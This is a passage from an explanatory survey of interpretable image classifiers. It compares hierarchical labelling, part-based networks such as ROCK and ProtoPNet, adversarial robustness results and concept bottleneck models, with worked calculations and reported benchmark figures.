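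Whether this counts as a contradiction depends on the definition. *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (2020) considers classifiers that accept every label whose score reaches some threshold. It requires that a subclass never score higher than its superclass, so that a classifier can't accept "truck" while rejecting "vehicle", whatever the threshold. Summing the subclass probabilities always meets this condition, because the sum can't be smaller than any one of them. In the example, "vehicle" scores 0.45 and "truck" 0.40. The apparent conflict arises only because the display selects the highest-scoring label separately at each level.

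Both rules make the network a chain with an unusually simple label predictor. Under the summing rule, each subclass has a weight of 1 for its own superclass and 0 for the others, so a user can check the calculation by hand. But as with the flamingo and the bird, the hard part is recognising the truck.

### What training on fine labels does for accuracy

Designers sometimes support fine-to-coarse classifiers by pointing out that they are more accurate. Chen and colleagues tested this by training the same kind of network twice, once on coarse labels and once on fine ones, changing only the number of outputs. They then scored both on the coarse task, with these results:

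| Coarse task | Subclasses | Trained on coarse labels | Trained on fine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 98.42% | 99.20% |
| 20 groups (CIFAR-100) | 100 | 85.04% | 85.05% |
| 10 animal groups (CIFAR-100) | 50 | 81.42% | 83.44% |
| Dog or cat (ImageNet) | 10 | 92.68% | 94.67% |
| Fruit or vegetable (ImageNet) | 17 | 89.65% | 93.15% |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of very small pictures. Training on fine labels almost halved the errors in sorting CIFAR-10 pictures into animals and vehicles, but made no real difference in sorting CIFAR-100 pictures into 20 groups. On CIFAR-10 and the two ImageNet tasks, a network trained on 40% of the pictures with fine labels did better than one trained on all of them with coarse labels. Chen and colleagues suggest that fine labels make a network learn more features, because telling a Persian cat from a Siamese takes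 more features than telling a cat from a dog.

In *Your "Flamingo" is My "Bird"*, Chang, Pang and colleagues (2020) trained one network to predict both the order and the family of the birds in CUB, and varied how much weight each task had in training. Giving family more weight improved the network's predictions of order, but giving order more weight made its predictions of family worse.

They used this finding to design a network that predicts order, family and species. It divides the image features into three parts, one per level. The order classifier uses all three parts, the family classifier uses its own part and the species part, and the species classifier uses only its own. During training, errors in predicting the order cannot alter the features reserved for family and species. This network identified the order correctly 96.4% of the time and the species 78.0%, compared with 95.4%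 and 74.2% for a network in which all three classifiers share the same features.

The order classifier in this design benefits from features learned for species, but it doesn't use the predicted species as input. Deleting the species classifier after training would leave every order prediction unchanged. An improvement in coarse accuracy therefore doesn't show that the fine predictions helped produce the coarse label.

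The improvement isn't universal either. Pirovano and colleagues trained small networks to sort eight handwritten Japanese characters into two groups of four. Training on the individual characters helped when there were few pictures, but training directly on the two groups worked better when there were more. Results on three other image collections followed the same pattern.

Their explanation begins with the loss. If a picture shows a dog, training on fine labels penalises the network by −log p(dog). This penalty splits into two parts:

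```
−log p(dog)  =  −log p(animal)  +  −log [ p(dog) / p(animal) ]
```

The first term on the right is the loss for the coarse task, and the second penalises confusing the dog with other animals. For the blurred picture, the probabilities are 0.18 for "dog" and 0.55 for "animal". Using natural logarithms, the total loss is 1.71, of which 0.60 comes from the coarse task and 1.12 from confusion among animals, allowing for rounding. When there are few training pictures, the second term can help the network learn features that also work on new pictures. When there are many, a small network may use some of its limited capacity on distinctions that the coarse task doesn't need.

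How much fine labels help depends on how they are grouped into coarse categories. Pirovano and colleagues tested different groupings of the cats, dogs, cars and trucks in CIFAR-10. Training on the four fine labels consistently beat training on the two coarse ones when the task was to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars, but never when it was to separate animals from vehicles. The first task requires a network to distinguish cats from dogs and cars from trucks, which is what the fine labels train it to do. For the second, it can detect paws or wheels and ignore the rest.

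They confirmed the effect with artificial data in which points lie on concentric circles and the coarse label alternates from one circle to the next. When every circle had its own fine label, training on fine labels never did worse than training on coarse ones. The benefit shrank as they mixed the fine labels more within each circle.

The results seem to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, who found that fine labels helped in classifying animals against vehicles. But their network for that task had 11.1 million adjustable weights, while Pirovano and colleagues' regrouping experiment used a network with a single layer of 30 hidden units. Fine labels generally helped more when a network had many weights per training picture. This trend reversed for AlexNet, a larger network, when the number of weights per picture was very high, and the researchers don't yet know why.

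Fine labels improved accuracy most for a category that combines cats and trucks, an unnatural way to sort pictures. This is the most telling result for interpretability because it means a gain in accuracy is not evidence that the network has adopted a human way of reasoning from kinds to categories.

In *Bidirectional Logits Tree*, Lu, Xu and colleagues built a chain and compared it with forks. Their network first scores the finest labels, such as 100 variants of aircraft. The classifier for the next level up reads only those scores, and so on to the coarsest level. Training also adjusts the finer classifiers in response to mistakes at the coarser levels. The researchers argue that in a fork, the easy coarse task dominates the shared features, which then lose the detail needed for fine labels.

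Lu and colleagues isolate the effect of the chain in the extended version of *Bidirectional Logits Tree* (2024). The chain raised accuracy on the aircraft variants from 79.35% with ordinary training to 81.07%. The full method, which also changes the training in other ways, reached 81.23%, and the fork designed by Chang and colleagues reached 80.72%, a difference within the reported margins of error. On CIFAR-100 the full method did no better than ordinary training. All these figures are for the finest labels. Lu and colleagues don't report coarse accuracy, so their results don't show whether the chain makes the derived category more accurate.

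Their chain is also harder to interpret than a sum, because a trained layer connects each level to the next. That layer may learn to treat a high score for a Boeing variant as evidence for some other manufacturer, so a user would have to inspect the learned weights to find out how the predicted manufacturer depends on the variant scores.

### When the levels agree

Researchers whose models predict labels at several levels at once often measure whether the predictions are compatible. *Visually Consistent Hierarchical Image Classification* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses two such measures. One is the share of pictures whose predicted labels conflict with the taxonomy, such as "plant" with "hummingbird". The other, full-path accuracy, is the share of pictures for which every level is right. With two levels and one fine label per picture, full-path accuracy is the same calculation as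 IA. The paper presents it as a measure of accuracy and consistency, a more modest description than "interpretability accuracy".

A model can identify the species in a picture and still get the broader categories wrong. In *The LLM Bottleneck*, Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) asked models that accept pictures about a million multiple-choice questions, with a separate question for each level of a taxonomy. Each question had one correct label and three wrong ones that another model had judged similar to the picture. GPT-4o, a general model that newer ones have since overtaken, chose the correct species for 87% of CUB birds and got all four levels right for 82%. BioCLIP 2, a model specialised in living things, chose the correct species for 96% of animal photographs from another collection but got every level right for only 42%.

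Dividing the second figure by the first gives the equivalent of IP, which is 0.44 for BioCLIP 2 on those animals. A system that looked up the higher levels from the species would have scored 1, so the low value rules out such a lookup. A low IP can therefore count against a claim that the label follows from the sub-concepts, but a high one can't establish it, because there are other ways to make the levels agree.

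One way to get coarse and fine predictions that agree is to train the network for agreement. *Hierarchical Classification for Improved Histopathology Image Analysis* (2026) describes a network for tissue images with an extra loss that pulls together the features behind its coarse and fine predictions. The loss is meant to prevent results such as "cancer" beside "chronic gastritis", and the paper describes the resulting predictions as more interpretable. A pathologist would find them less confusing, but training two classifiers to give matching answers doesn't make either one use the other's answer.

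Another way is to correct the coarse prediction afterwards. In *A neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (2026), a rule replaces the coarse prediction if the fine classifier is confident and the coarse classifier gives too little probability to the matching superclass. The fine label therefore determines the coarse one only for the images where the rule makes a change, and a user who sees two matching labels can't tell whether the coarse one came from the rule or from the coarse classifier.

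Park and colleagues examined a forked network of the kind designed by Chang and colleagues, using heat maps that estimate which regions of a picture influenced each prediction. In one photograph, the fine classifier's heat map highlighted someone's headwear and the classifier correctly predicted "feather boa", while the coarse classifier's heat map highlighted a bicycle and its prediction was "motor vehicle". In another, the heat maps highlighted a bird's leg for the fine classifier and the whole bird for the coarse one, and both predictions were correct. The heat maps are only estimates, but they suggest that two classifiers in one network can respond to different objects.

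Park and colleagues propose to address this by making both levels use related regions. Their network divides the picture into small segments, predicts the fine label from them, then merges them into larger segments to predict the coarse label. On a set of ImageNet-based tasks, this raised full-path accuracy by 10 percentage points over comparable networks. The design gives better grounds for believing that "bird" and "hummingbird" refer to the same thing in the picture. However, the network predicts the coarse label from merged image features rather than the predicted fine label, so it doesn't derive "bird" from "hummingbird".

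Even when a classifier does derive the coarse category from the fine label, that label may not be the explanation a user wants. Hase, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes*, argue that each level needs its own evidence. Wheels help to show that something is an automobile, and sirens that it is an ambulance. The explanation "automobile, because ambulance" shows the user neither the wheels nor the sirens, which a classifier can show only if it finds parts.

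## Classifiers that find parts: segmentation and prototypes

A classifier that explains the label "ambulance" by showing wheels and sirens has to find them in the picture. Some designers train the network on pictures in which people have outlined and named the parts. Others train it with only the final labels, so that it learns which patches are useful, and show the user those patches beside similar ones from other pictures. Neither method would be necessary if ordinary classifiers already contained part detectors that anyone could read out.

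### Part detectors in ordinary networks

Early studies suggested that convolutional networks learn to detect parts of objects, because filters in the deeper layers seemed to respond to heads and wheels in the few pictures that researchers examined. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) made a systematic count in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* They used a version of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, that was trained to detect objects and had 256 filters in its last convolutional layer. Their photographs came from PASCAL-Part, a collection with outlined parts, and covered 105 kinds of part from 16 kinds of object.

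The researchers treated every local peak in a filter's feature map as a detection. A filter in the last layer responds to a region much larger than most parts, so they trained a correction that moved and resized each detection to fit the part. They also searched for the best combination of filters for each part. A detection counted as correct if its box and the part's true box overlapped by at least 40% of the total area they covered. The final score, average precision, is high only when the filters find most examples of a part and make few false detections.

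Of the 105 parts, 34 reached the pass mark of 30%. This was a modest result given that the test was made easier by showing the filters only cropped objects from the training photographs. Horse torsos scored 72% and cat heads 59%, but people's feet scored under 3%. When the researchers ignored false alarms and required only that the filters find more than half the examples of a part, 71 parts passed. Many filters evidently respond to many other things besides the part.

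The researchers then started from the filters instead of the parts. For each filter and each kind of object, an annotator looked at the ten pictures that activated the filter most strongly and judged whether at least seven showed the same thing in the highlighted area. On average, 7% of the filters matched a part, 3% matched a background such as grass, and 10% matched something else, often a colour or texture. Most matched nothing the annotators could identify. One filter responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats.

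The few part filters have a disproportionately large effect. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set the output of one filter at a time to zero and measured how far the score for the correct object fell. Only about nine filters made a clear difference for any one kind of object, and 40% of these were part filters. The score averaged 69.2 with every filter working. It fell by 48.6 when the researchers switched off the nine or so influential filters, and by 28.8 when they switched off all the others instead. So AlexNet did use some parts to recognise objects. But to find out which ones, a user would have to repeat the experiment for every kind of object, and many of the influential filters don't match any part that has a name.

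Networks newer than AlexNet seem to separate parts better. In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) sorted the patch features of DINOv2, a transformer trained on unlabelled pictures, into 1,024 groups and tested whether a group stood for the same part in different pictures. Starting from one outlined part, such as a head, they searched all the other pictures for the outlined region with the most similar mix of groups, which was the same kind of part 79.7% of the time. This result isn't comparable with the 34 parts out of 105, because the researchers trained the groups for the purpose and did not test individual filters. The groups also have no names, so a user still has to work out what each one stands for.

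### ROCK: parts, links and a score

ROCK, the network inspired by Biederman's theory, gets its part detectors by training them on named outlines. The parts are specific to a category, so "bird head" and "cat head" are separate outputs. Li and colleagues compute the label from these outputs with fixed rules:

1. The network divides the picture into a 28 × 28 grid. At each location it gives a probability to every part and to the background, and these sum to 1.
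2. ROCK then takes one category at a time and considers only that category's parts. If the background is at least as probable as all of them together, the location counts as background. Otherwise it goes to the most probable part.
3. For each part, ROCK keeps the largest connected region and discards the rest as likely mistakes.
4. It checks which parts touch. Each category has a list of links that common sense says should be there, such as a bird's head joined to its torso.
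5. For each link it finds, ROCK adds up the probabilities over the regions of the two parts. This sum is the link's confidence, P.
6. The category's score is a weighted average of these confidences, in which a missing link counts as zero.

In symbols, the score of category c is

```
S_c = Σ (N_r · match_r · P_r) / Σ N_r
```

where r runs over the category's links, match_r is 1 if ROCK finds the link and 0 if it doesn't, and N_r is the number of times the link occurs in the training pictures. Common links therefore count for more. ROCK returns the category with the highest score.

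Suppose that in one picture the bird head covers three locations with a probability of 0.9 each, the torso five locations with 0.8, and the wing four locations with 0.5. The head and wing both touch the torso, and ROCK finds no tail. With invented values for N, the calculation for "bird" is:

| Link | N | P | N × P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head–torso | 80 | 2.7 + 4.0 = 6.7 | 536 |
| Torso–wing | 60 | 4.0 + 2.0 = 6.0 | 360 |
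| Torso–tail | 60 | missing | 0 |

The score for "bird" is (536 + 360) / 200 = 4.48. If "cat head" has a probability of 0.05 at the three head locations and "cat torso" has 0.1 at the five torso locations, and both exceed the background there, ROCK also detects a faint cat's head joined to a faint cat's torso. That link has a confidence of 3 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.65. If it carries 90 of the 200 points of weight for cats, and ROCK finds no other cat links, the score for "cat" is 0.65 × 90 / 200 = 0.29. The score for "bird" is higher, so ROCK labels the picture "bird".

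Anyone can follow the last step of ROCK. In the invented example, a gap between the wing and the torso would lower the bird's score to 2.68, and a user could see exactly why. But the rules matter less to the classification than their prominence suggests. When Li and colleagues dropped them and added up the part probabilities for each category, accuracy on a ten-category task rose from 80.7% to 84.8%. The bird in the example wins mainly because the network has already given "bird head" 0.9 and "cat head" 0.05, and nothing in ROCK explains that difference. Explaining the label "bird" by the presence of a bird's head therefore has some of the same weakness as explaining it by saying the animal is a flamingo.

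### Segmenting first and classifying second

At about the same time, Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, built a similar chain but trained its last step instead of writing rules for it. A segmentation network marks the parts, and a very small classifier receives only the resulting maps. One version shrinks each part's map to a 4 × 4 grid. Another reduces each part to five numbers: how strongly it is present, the two coordinates of its centre, and its spread in height and width. With 40 kinds of part, this second version would choose the label using just 200 numbers.

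Sitawarin and colleagues train both stages together on a weighted sum of two losses:

```
L = (1 − w) · L_label + w · L_parts
```

Errors in the predicted label therefore also change the segmentation network during training, whereas in ROCK only the part outlines train it. Joint training can shift the maps towards whatever helps predict the label, even where this makes them less accurate about the parts. The last step is also harder to check than ROCK's, because it is a trained network, though a tiny one, and has no list of links specifying how the parts should fit together.

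### Resistance to altered pictures

Both groups built these chains mainly to resist adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny pixel changes chosen to make a classifier fail. Researchers limit the size of the change, for instance to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale used for each colour value. People barely notice such changes, and ROCK was modelled on human recognition in the hope that it would be equally hard to fool.

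The results supported this. On the task with ten categories, ROCK and three ordinary networks had similar accuracy on unaltered pictures, at 80% to 82%. When AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, changed each value by at most 1, ROCK classified 23.3% of pictures correctly, compared with 3.9% for the best ordinary network. The advantage was smaller on a task with 125 categories, where ROCK classified 28.7% correctly and the best ordinary network 22.2% when changes were limited to 0.5.

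Sitawarin and colleagues compared their part-based networks with ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. They trained both on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training, and tuned it so that the part-based networks were at least as accurate as ResNet-50 on unaltered pictures. The figures below are for the version with five numbers per part and a limit of 8.

| Task | ResNet-50, unaltered | ResNet-50, attacked | Part-based, unaltered | Part-based, attacked |
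|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 broad categories (PartImageNet) | 90.6% | 7.7% | 90.8% | 24.1% |
| Person or vehicle (Cityscapes) | 96.7% | 52.5% | 97.1% | 63.0% |
| 5 categories (PASCAL-Part) | 80.2% | 12.6% | 88.5% | 29.5% |

The part-based networks were also more accurate than ResNet-50 when the researchers pasted objects onto backgrounds from other categories (65.1% against 58.6%). Although the small classifier never receives the picture, the segmentation network processes all of it, so an unusual background can still change which parts that network reports.

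Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, raise two objections to this evidence. Two of them, Xiao Li and Xiaolin Hu, had also worked on ROCK. The first objection is that both groups used small collections of objects that divide easily into parts. The second is that ROCK may appear more robust than it is. Efficient attacks follow the gradient, which indicates how the output would change with each pixel. ROCK's test for a link gives only yes or no, so it supplies no useful gradient, and an attack may fail for that reason.

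ROCK's designers anticipated this problem, so they wrote five attacks that avoid the yes-or-no step and tried three others that need no gradient. On the ten-category task with a limit of 4, RayS, which uses only the final labels, reduced accuracy to 22.5% for ROCK and 12.2% for the best ordinary network. ROCK's advantage is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain because a better attack could lower ROCK's accuracy further.

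To test the approach on a larger scale, the researchers behind PartImageNet++ had parts outlined in 100 pictures for each of the 1,000 categories in the standard ImageNet task. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours on the work. A network trained on these outlines then marked the parts in the remaining training pictures, more than a million of them. The researchers gave adversarial training to an ordinary network, a two-stage network of the kind designed by Sitawarin and colleagues, and a new design of their own called MPM:

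| Network | Weights in use | Unaltered | Attacked, limit 4 | Attacked, limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.6 million | 67.1% | 38.1% | 12.6% |
| Two-stage | 60.9 million | 67.3% | 38.7% | 13.0% |
| MPM | 25.6 million | 67.8% | 39.1% | 13.6% |

The two-stage network was about half a percentage point more accurate under attack, which may be chance, and had more than twice as many weights. This gain is far smaller than the 10 to 17 points in the earlier comparisons, though those used different training and easier tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

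MPM was the most robust of the three networks, but it uses parts only during training. Extra layers predict the parts from the network's intermediate features, which pushes those features to carry information about parts. The designers then remove the extra layers, leaving an ordinary classifier that outputs no part predictions.

*PartImageNet++ Dataset* nevertheless presents MPM as closer to human vision. The researchers measured how much networks' mistakes on distorted pictures overlapped with people's, beyond what chance would produce. An ordinary network scored 0.195, and training with parts raised this to 0.204. Adversarial training without parts raised it to 0.252, and the two together gave 0.261. Most of the increase therefore came from adversarial training, which doesn't depend on parts.

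### Why robustness doesn't test an explanation

A robustness test measures whether the label stays correct when someone alters the pixels, but a wrong label can still have a faithful explanation. If an attack changes the parts ROCK detects from "bird head" and "bird torso" to "cat head" and "cat torso", and the label changes to "cat", ROCK fails the test even though the parts it displays produced the label. MPM would pass such tests more often, although it doesn't explain its labels.

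Sitawarin and colleagues saw attacks work in much this way. A successful attack could give most of the object's area the wrong part names while leaving the parts' shapes roughly right. A user would then see a tidy set of parts from the wrong animal, which is harder to recognise as a mistake than a jumble.

A network can be robust without being trained to find real parts. Sitawarin and colleagues also trained their five-number network without the part outlines, so its maps no longer had to correspond to parts. After adversarial training, it classified 39.9% of attacked pictures correctly, slightly more than the 39.2% for the same design trained with outlines. The outlines did raise accuracy on unaltered pictures, from 78.1% to 86.5%. Accuracy and robustness usually trade off, so outlines might still improve robustness if the two networks were equally accurate on unaltered pictures. But one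 could not tell from the results under attack alone which network's maps showed real parts.

Li and colleagues did something similar with ROCK, using an algorithm to divide the objects in 45 categories into regions without any labels. The regions had no clear meaning, so the researchers couldn't write common-sense rules for them and instead adopted any link that occurred in 90% of a category's pictures. With a limit of 1, this version classified 19.6% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 22.6% for ROCK with real parts and 8.0% for the best ordinary network. Most of the gain in robustness remained without meaningful parts, although accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 69.1% to 61.0%.

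Testing the robustness of the parts themselves would be more informative. If an invisible change to the pixels makes a network label a wing as a leg, its "wing" output isn't tracking what people call a wing. Most of the networks trained by Sitawarin and colleagues named the correct part at more than 80% of locations in unaltered pictures and at about 70% under adversarial attack.

### ProtoPNet: comparing patches

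Outlining parts takes thousands of hours, and ProtoPNet avoids it by learning from the labels alone. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, describe how it classifies the bird photographs in CUB:

1. A convolutional network turns the picture into a 7 × 7 grid, with a vector of 128 to 512 numbers at each of the 49 positions. Each vector describes roughly one patch of the picture.
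2. ProtoPNet stores ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all. A prototype is a vector of the same length.
3. For each prototype, it calculates the squared distance d² to all 49 vectors, keeps the smallest, and converts it into a similarity score.
4. For each species, it multiplies the similarity scores by weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total becomes the label.

The similarity score is

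```
similarity = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )
```

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The score is high when some patch nearly matches the prototype and approaches zero as the distance grows.

In the first of three training stages, ProtoPNet adjusts the network and the prototypes together. The loss penalises wrong labels, pulls at least one patch of each picture towards a prototype of the correct species, and pushes the picture's patches away from the prototypes of other species. The weights between prototypes and species stay fixed during this stage, at 1 for a prototype's own species and −0.5 for any other.

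The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype, which until then is only a list of numbers, with the nearest patch vector from the training pictures of its species. The program can then display the real patch that the vector represents.

In the last stage, ProtoPNet adjusts the weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero, to avoid explanations of the form "it is this species because it doesn't look like that one".

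The following example shows the calculation for two woodpecker species with two prototypes each. The distances are invented, ε is 0.0001 and the logarithms are natural.

| Prototype | d² | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied, head | 0.02 | 3.93 |
| Red-bellied, wing | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| Downy, head | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Downy, wing | 1.00 | 0.69 |

With the initial weights, the totals are

```
red-bellied:  3.93 + 2.40 − 0.5 × (1.10 + 0.69)  =   5.43
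downy:        1.10 + 0.69 − 0.5 × (3.93 + 2.40)  =  −1.37
```

and the label is "red-bellied woodpecker". If the last stage reduces the negative weights to zero and leaves the others at 1, the totals become 6.3 and 1.8. The formula favours close matches. Reducing d² from 1.00 to 0.50 adds only 0.41 to the similarity, but reducing it from 0.10 to 0.02 adds 1.53, so one very close match can outweigh several vague ones. In a real example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.50 against a head prototype of its species and 4.39 against a wing prototype.

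Projection changes the prototypes, but Chen and colleagues prove that under certain conditions it can't change a correct label. If the prototypes move only a little, no species' total can shift against the correct answer by more than m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m is the number of prototypes per species and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how far the prototypes are allowed to move. The label is safe if the correct species leads by at least twice this limit. With ten prototypes per species, the limit is never below 6.9, so the proof covers only pictures in which the correct species leads by almost 14 points or more. For smaller leads, one has to measure the effect of projection.

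Whether prototypes improve accuracy in ProtoPNet depends on the underlying network. On CUB photographs cropped to the bird, ProtoPNet scored 78.0% with VGG19, which scored 75.1% without prototypes. It also scored 78.0% with ResNet-152, which scored 81.5% without them. Adding together the totals of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but tripled the number of prototypes a user would have to consider.

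The label depends only on the similarity scores, so ProtoPNet is a chain, and a user can check the sum by hand. It is much less clear what each score measures. The program shows two patches and a number, and the user has to guess whether the patches match in colour, pattern, shape or something no person would notice. The patch boundaries are also an estimate, because the program enlarges the 7 × 7 similarity map to the size of the picture and draws a rectangle around the highest 5% of pixels. Only a separate experiment can establish whether that region drives the score. Some prototypes turned out to represent background, and Chen and colleagues suggest removing those whose closest training patches come from a mixture of species.

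### Sharing parts between classes

Each of ProtoPNet's prototypes belongs to one species, so two kinds of sparrow cannot share a wing prototype. ProtoTree, which Nauta, van Bree and Seifert published in 2021, shares prototypes between classes by arranging them in a decision tree. Each branching point compares the picture with one prototype and uses the result to choose the next branch. The last branch ends in a prediction. A user can follow a short series of comparisons instead of checking 2,000 scores, but one bad match near the top can send the picture down the wrong side of the tree.

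Other designs divide the whole object into a few regions shared by all classes. Huang and Li (2020), in *Interpretable and Accurate Fine-grained Recognition via Region Grouping*, train a network to learn a small dictionary of part vectors and assign each position in the picture to the nearest ones. Class labels alone don't specify what counts as a part, so Huang and Li also assume that a part should be either clearly present or clearly absent in any one picture, and that in CUB nearly every part should be present in nearly every picture. The network then combines the features within each region, gives each region a weight, and predicts the label from the weighted features. PDiscoNet (2023) also learns a few shared parts from class labels. It adds penalties that favour compact, distinct regions that follow the object when the picture is shifted or rotated.

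A region map of this kind shows where a part is, but the label predictor also receives a full vector of features from each region. A user might therefore learn that the wing had a weight of 0.4 without learning whether its colour, markings or outline mattered. ROCK's last step, by contrast, receives only the part maps.

DisParQ, which Pardyl and colleagues built on DINOv2, addresses this gap by recording each region's appearance separately. It selects at most 16 of its 1,024 groups for a picture and assigns every location to exactly one of them. It then measures how each region differs from the typical member of its group and replaces that difference with a code from a fixed list. Two wheels can therefore share a group but have different codes. A small transformer, the decoder, reconstructs DINOv2's summary of the whole picture using only the groups, their locations and the codes. A simple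 classifier then predicts the label from the reconstruction.

DisParQ is almost as accurate as a classifier that uses DINOv2's own summary. It scored 83.2% on ImageNet, compared with 83.4%, and 89.4% on CUB, compared with 90.4%. But without the appearance codes, its accuracy fell by 12.2 percentage points, so much of the information that separates the classes is in those codes. They have no names, and a user can interpret them only by looking at examples.

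The decoder also removes the simple sum that made ProtoPNet's last step easy to check. To find out which parts matter, Pardyl and colleagues delete one group from the description, run the decoder again and measure how far the label's score falls. The four groups with the largest effects accounted for 56% to 100% of the total fall. Because this test changes the description itself, it gives better evidence of what the label depends on than a weight or a heat map would. The researchers caution that the groups alone don't establish that a prediction is causally grounded.

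### What a name adds

In the segmentation designs, annotators decide what the parts are. If ROCK labels part of a branch as a bird's wing, anyone can compare that region with an outline of the real wing and count the label as an error. ProtoPNet's prototypes have no part labels, so when it gives two patches a similarity of 4.4, the user may find the match unconvincing but has no correct value to compare the score with. Researchers therefore can't measure concept accuracy, or use joint scoring, which depends on it, unless someone works out afterwards what each prototype stands for.

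Pardyl and colleagues compared annotated parts with those found by several systems that learn parts without labels. They matched each learned part to the annotated part it overlapped most, then divided the area the two shared by the total area they covered. DisParQ scored highest, with an average of 36%. A low score isn't necessarily a fault, because the most useful region may have no name. For example, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found AlexNet filters that responded to just the bottom of a bicycle wheel, or to a wing and tail together.

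The parts that annotators name can also be arbitrary. For PartImageNet++, researchers took the parts of a hammer from Wikidata and asked volunteers which parts of an animal mattered to them. They wanted at least three parts for most objects, so they split the stick of a maraca into a joint and a handle. A flatworm has no obvious parts, so its only labelled part is the whole flatworm, and detecting that part doesn't explain how a classifier recognised the animal.

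Still, users can correct mistakes about parts that have names, as with the "yellow belly" score. If ROCK misses a bird's tail, a user can draw it in and apply the rules again. She can change a ProtoPNet similarity score just as easily, but she can't tell what the score should be, because nobody has defined what the prototype represents.

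## Concept bottlenecks and the test of editing predictions

Unlike ProtoPNet's prototypes, the concepts in a concept bottleneck model have annotated values, so a user who disagrees with a predicted concept knows what value to replace it with. Koh and colleagues tested their models by correcting the predicted concepts, recomputing the label and measuring whether it improved. A model that ignores its concepts would fail this test. But passing is weaker evidence of interpretability than the concepts' names suggest, and in some models correcting a concept makes the label predictions less accurate.

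### Forerunners from 2009

Chains of this kind are older than deep networks. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) built a program that decides whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 classifiers to score each photograph for describable traits, such as a moustache, a round jaw or eyeglasses. A final classifier uses only the two sets of 65 scores to make the decision. The accuracy of the trait classifiers ranged from 64% for wavy hair to 95.5% for whether the photograph was in colour. Even so, the program's error rate on a standard test was 24% lower than the best earlier result.

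The same researchers also tried scores without descriptive names, each measuring how closely an eye, nose or mouth resembled a particular reference person's. These scores cut the error rate by 26%, so nameable traits had no advantage in accuracy.

In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) used attributes to recognise animals for which they had no training pictures. They started from a table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with 50 kinds of animal. A program that has learned to detect the attributes in pictures of some animals can recognise a new animal from its row in the table. Their collection has 30,475 pictures, according to the Institute of Science and Technology Austria's page *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification*. Every picture of the same kind of animal has the same attribute values,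 whether or not the attributes are visible in it.

Networks that predict the label directly from pixels soon became more accurate than such programs. Koh and colleagues returned to the idea in 2020 to test whether a modern network could compete while predicting the label only from named concepts.

### Three ways to train the two stages

Their conversion of an ordinary network is simple. They resize one of its layers to have as many outputs as there are concepts, and add a loss that penalises each output for differing from its annotated value. The layers up to that point become the concept encoder g, and the rest become the label predictor f. Write L_C for the concept loss, added up over all the concepts, and L_Y for the label loss. The researchers compared three ways of training g and f with a standard network that has the same layers but no concept loss:

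```
independent:  g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c);   f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y)
sequential:   g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c);   then f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y)
joint:        g and f minimise Σ [ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_C(g(x), c) ]
standard:     g and f minimise Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y)
```

Each sum runs over the training pictures. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts, but in use it receives g's predictions. If g tends to output only 0.7 for clearly visible beaks, f has not been trained on such values. In sequential training, f learns from g's predictions, so it can adjust to these tendencies.

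In joint training, mistakes in the predicted label also change g, so the "beak" score can drift towards whatever helps f choose the right species. λ sets how heavily training penalises that drift. As λ approaches zero, the joint model becomes the standard network, and a very large λ gives something close to sequential training.

### Knee x-rays and birds

The x-ray task uses 36,369 knee images from 4,172 people. The network predicts a grade from 0 to 3 for the severity of arthritis. Its ten concepts describe features such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The task is unusually well suited to predicting concepts first and then the grade from them, because radiologists themselves use these features to assign the grade.

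The x-ray concepts are flawed, however, because the project that collected the images recorded most of these features only for people who had reached a certain arthritis grade in at least one knee at some visit. Following earlier work, Koh and colleagues entered zero for everyone else. A zero for "bone spur" can therefore mean that a radiologist found none or that nobody checked, and a value above zero also shows that the person had arthritis at some visit.

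For birds, the researchers used the 112 CUB attributes and set their values for each species by majority vote. In the table, the x-ray error is the root mean square difference between predicted and true grades. The bird errors are the shares of species and attributes that were predicted incorrectly.

| Training | Grade error, x-rays | Label error, birds | Concept error, birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.034 |
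| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.093 (probe) |

On x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. On birds, the bottleneck reduced accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. A concept error of 0.034 means that, on average, almost four of the 112 attributes are wrong in each photograph.

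Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* that joint training gives the best labels, independent training gives the best concepts, and sequential training combines the drawbacks of both. These figures support this only in part. Independent and sequential training produce g in the same way, so any difference between their concepts is due to chance. On birds, the joint model had slightly better concepts than either, and on x-rays, the sequential model's grades were as good as the joint model's.

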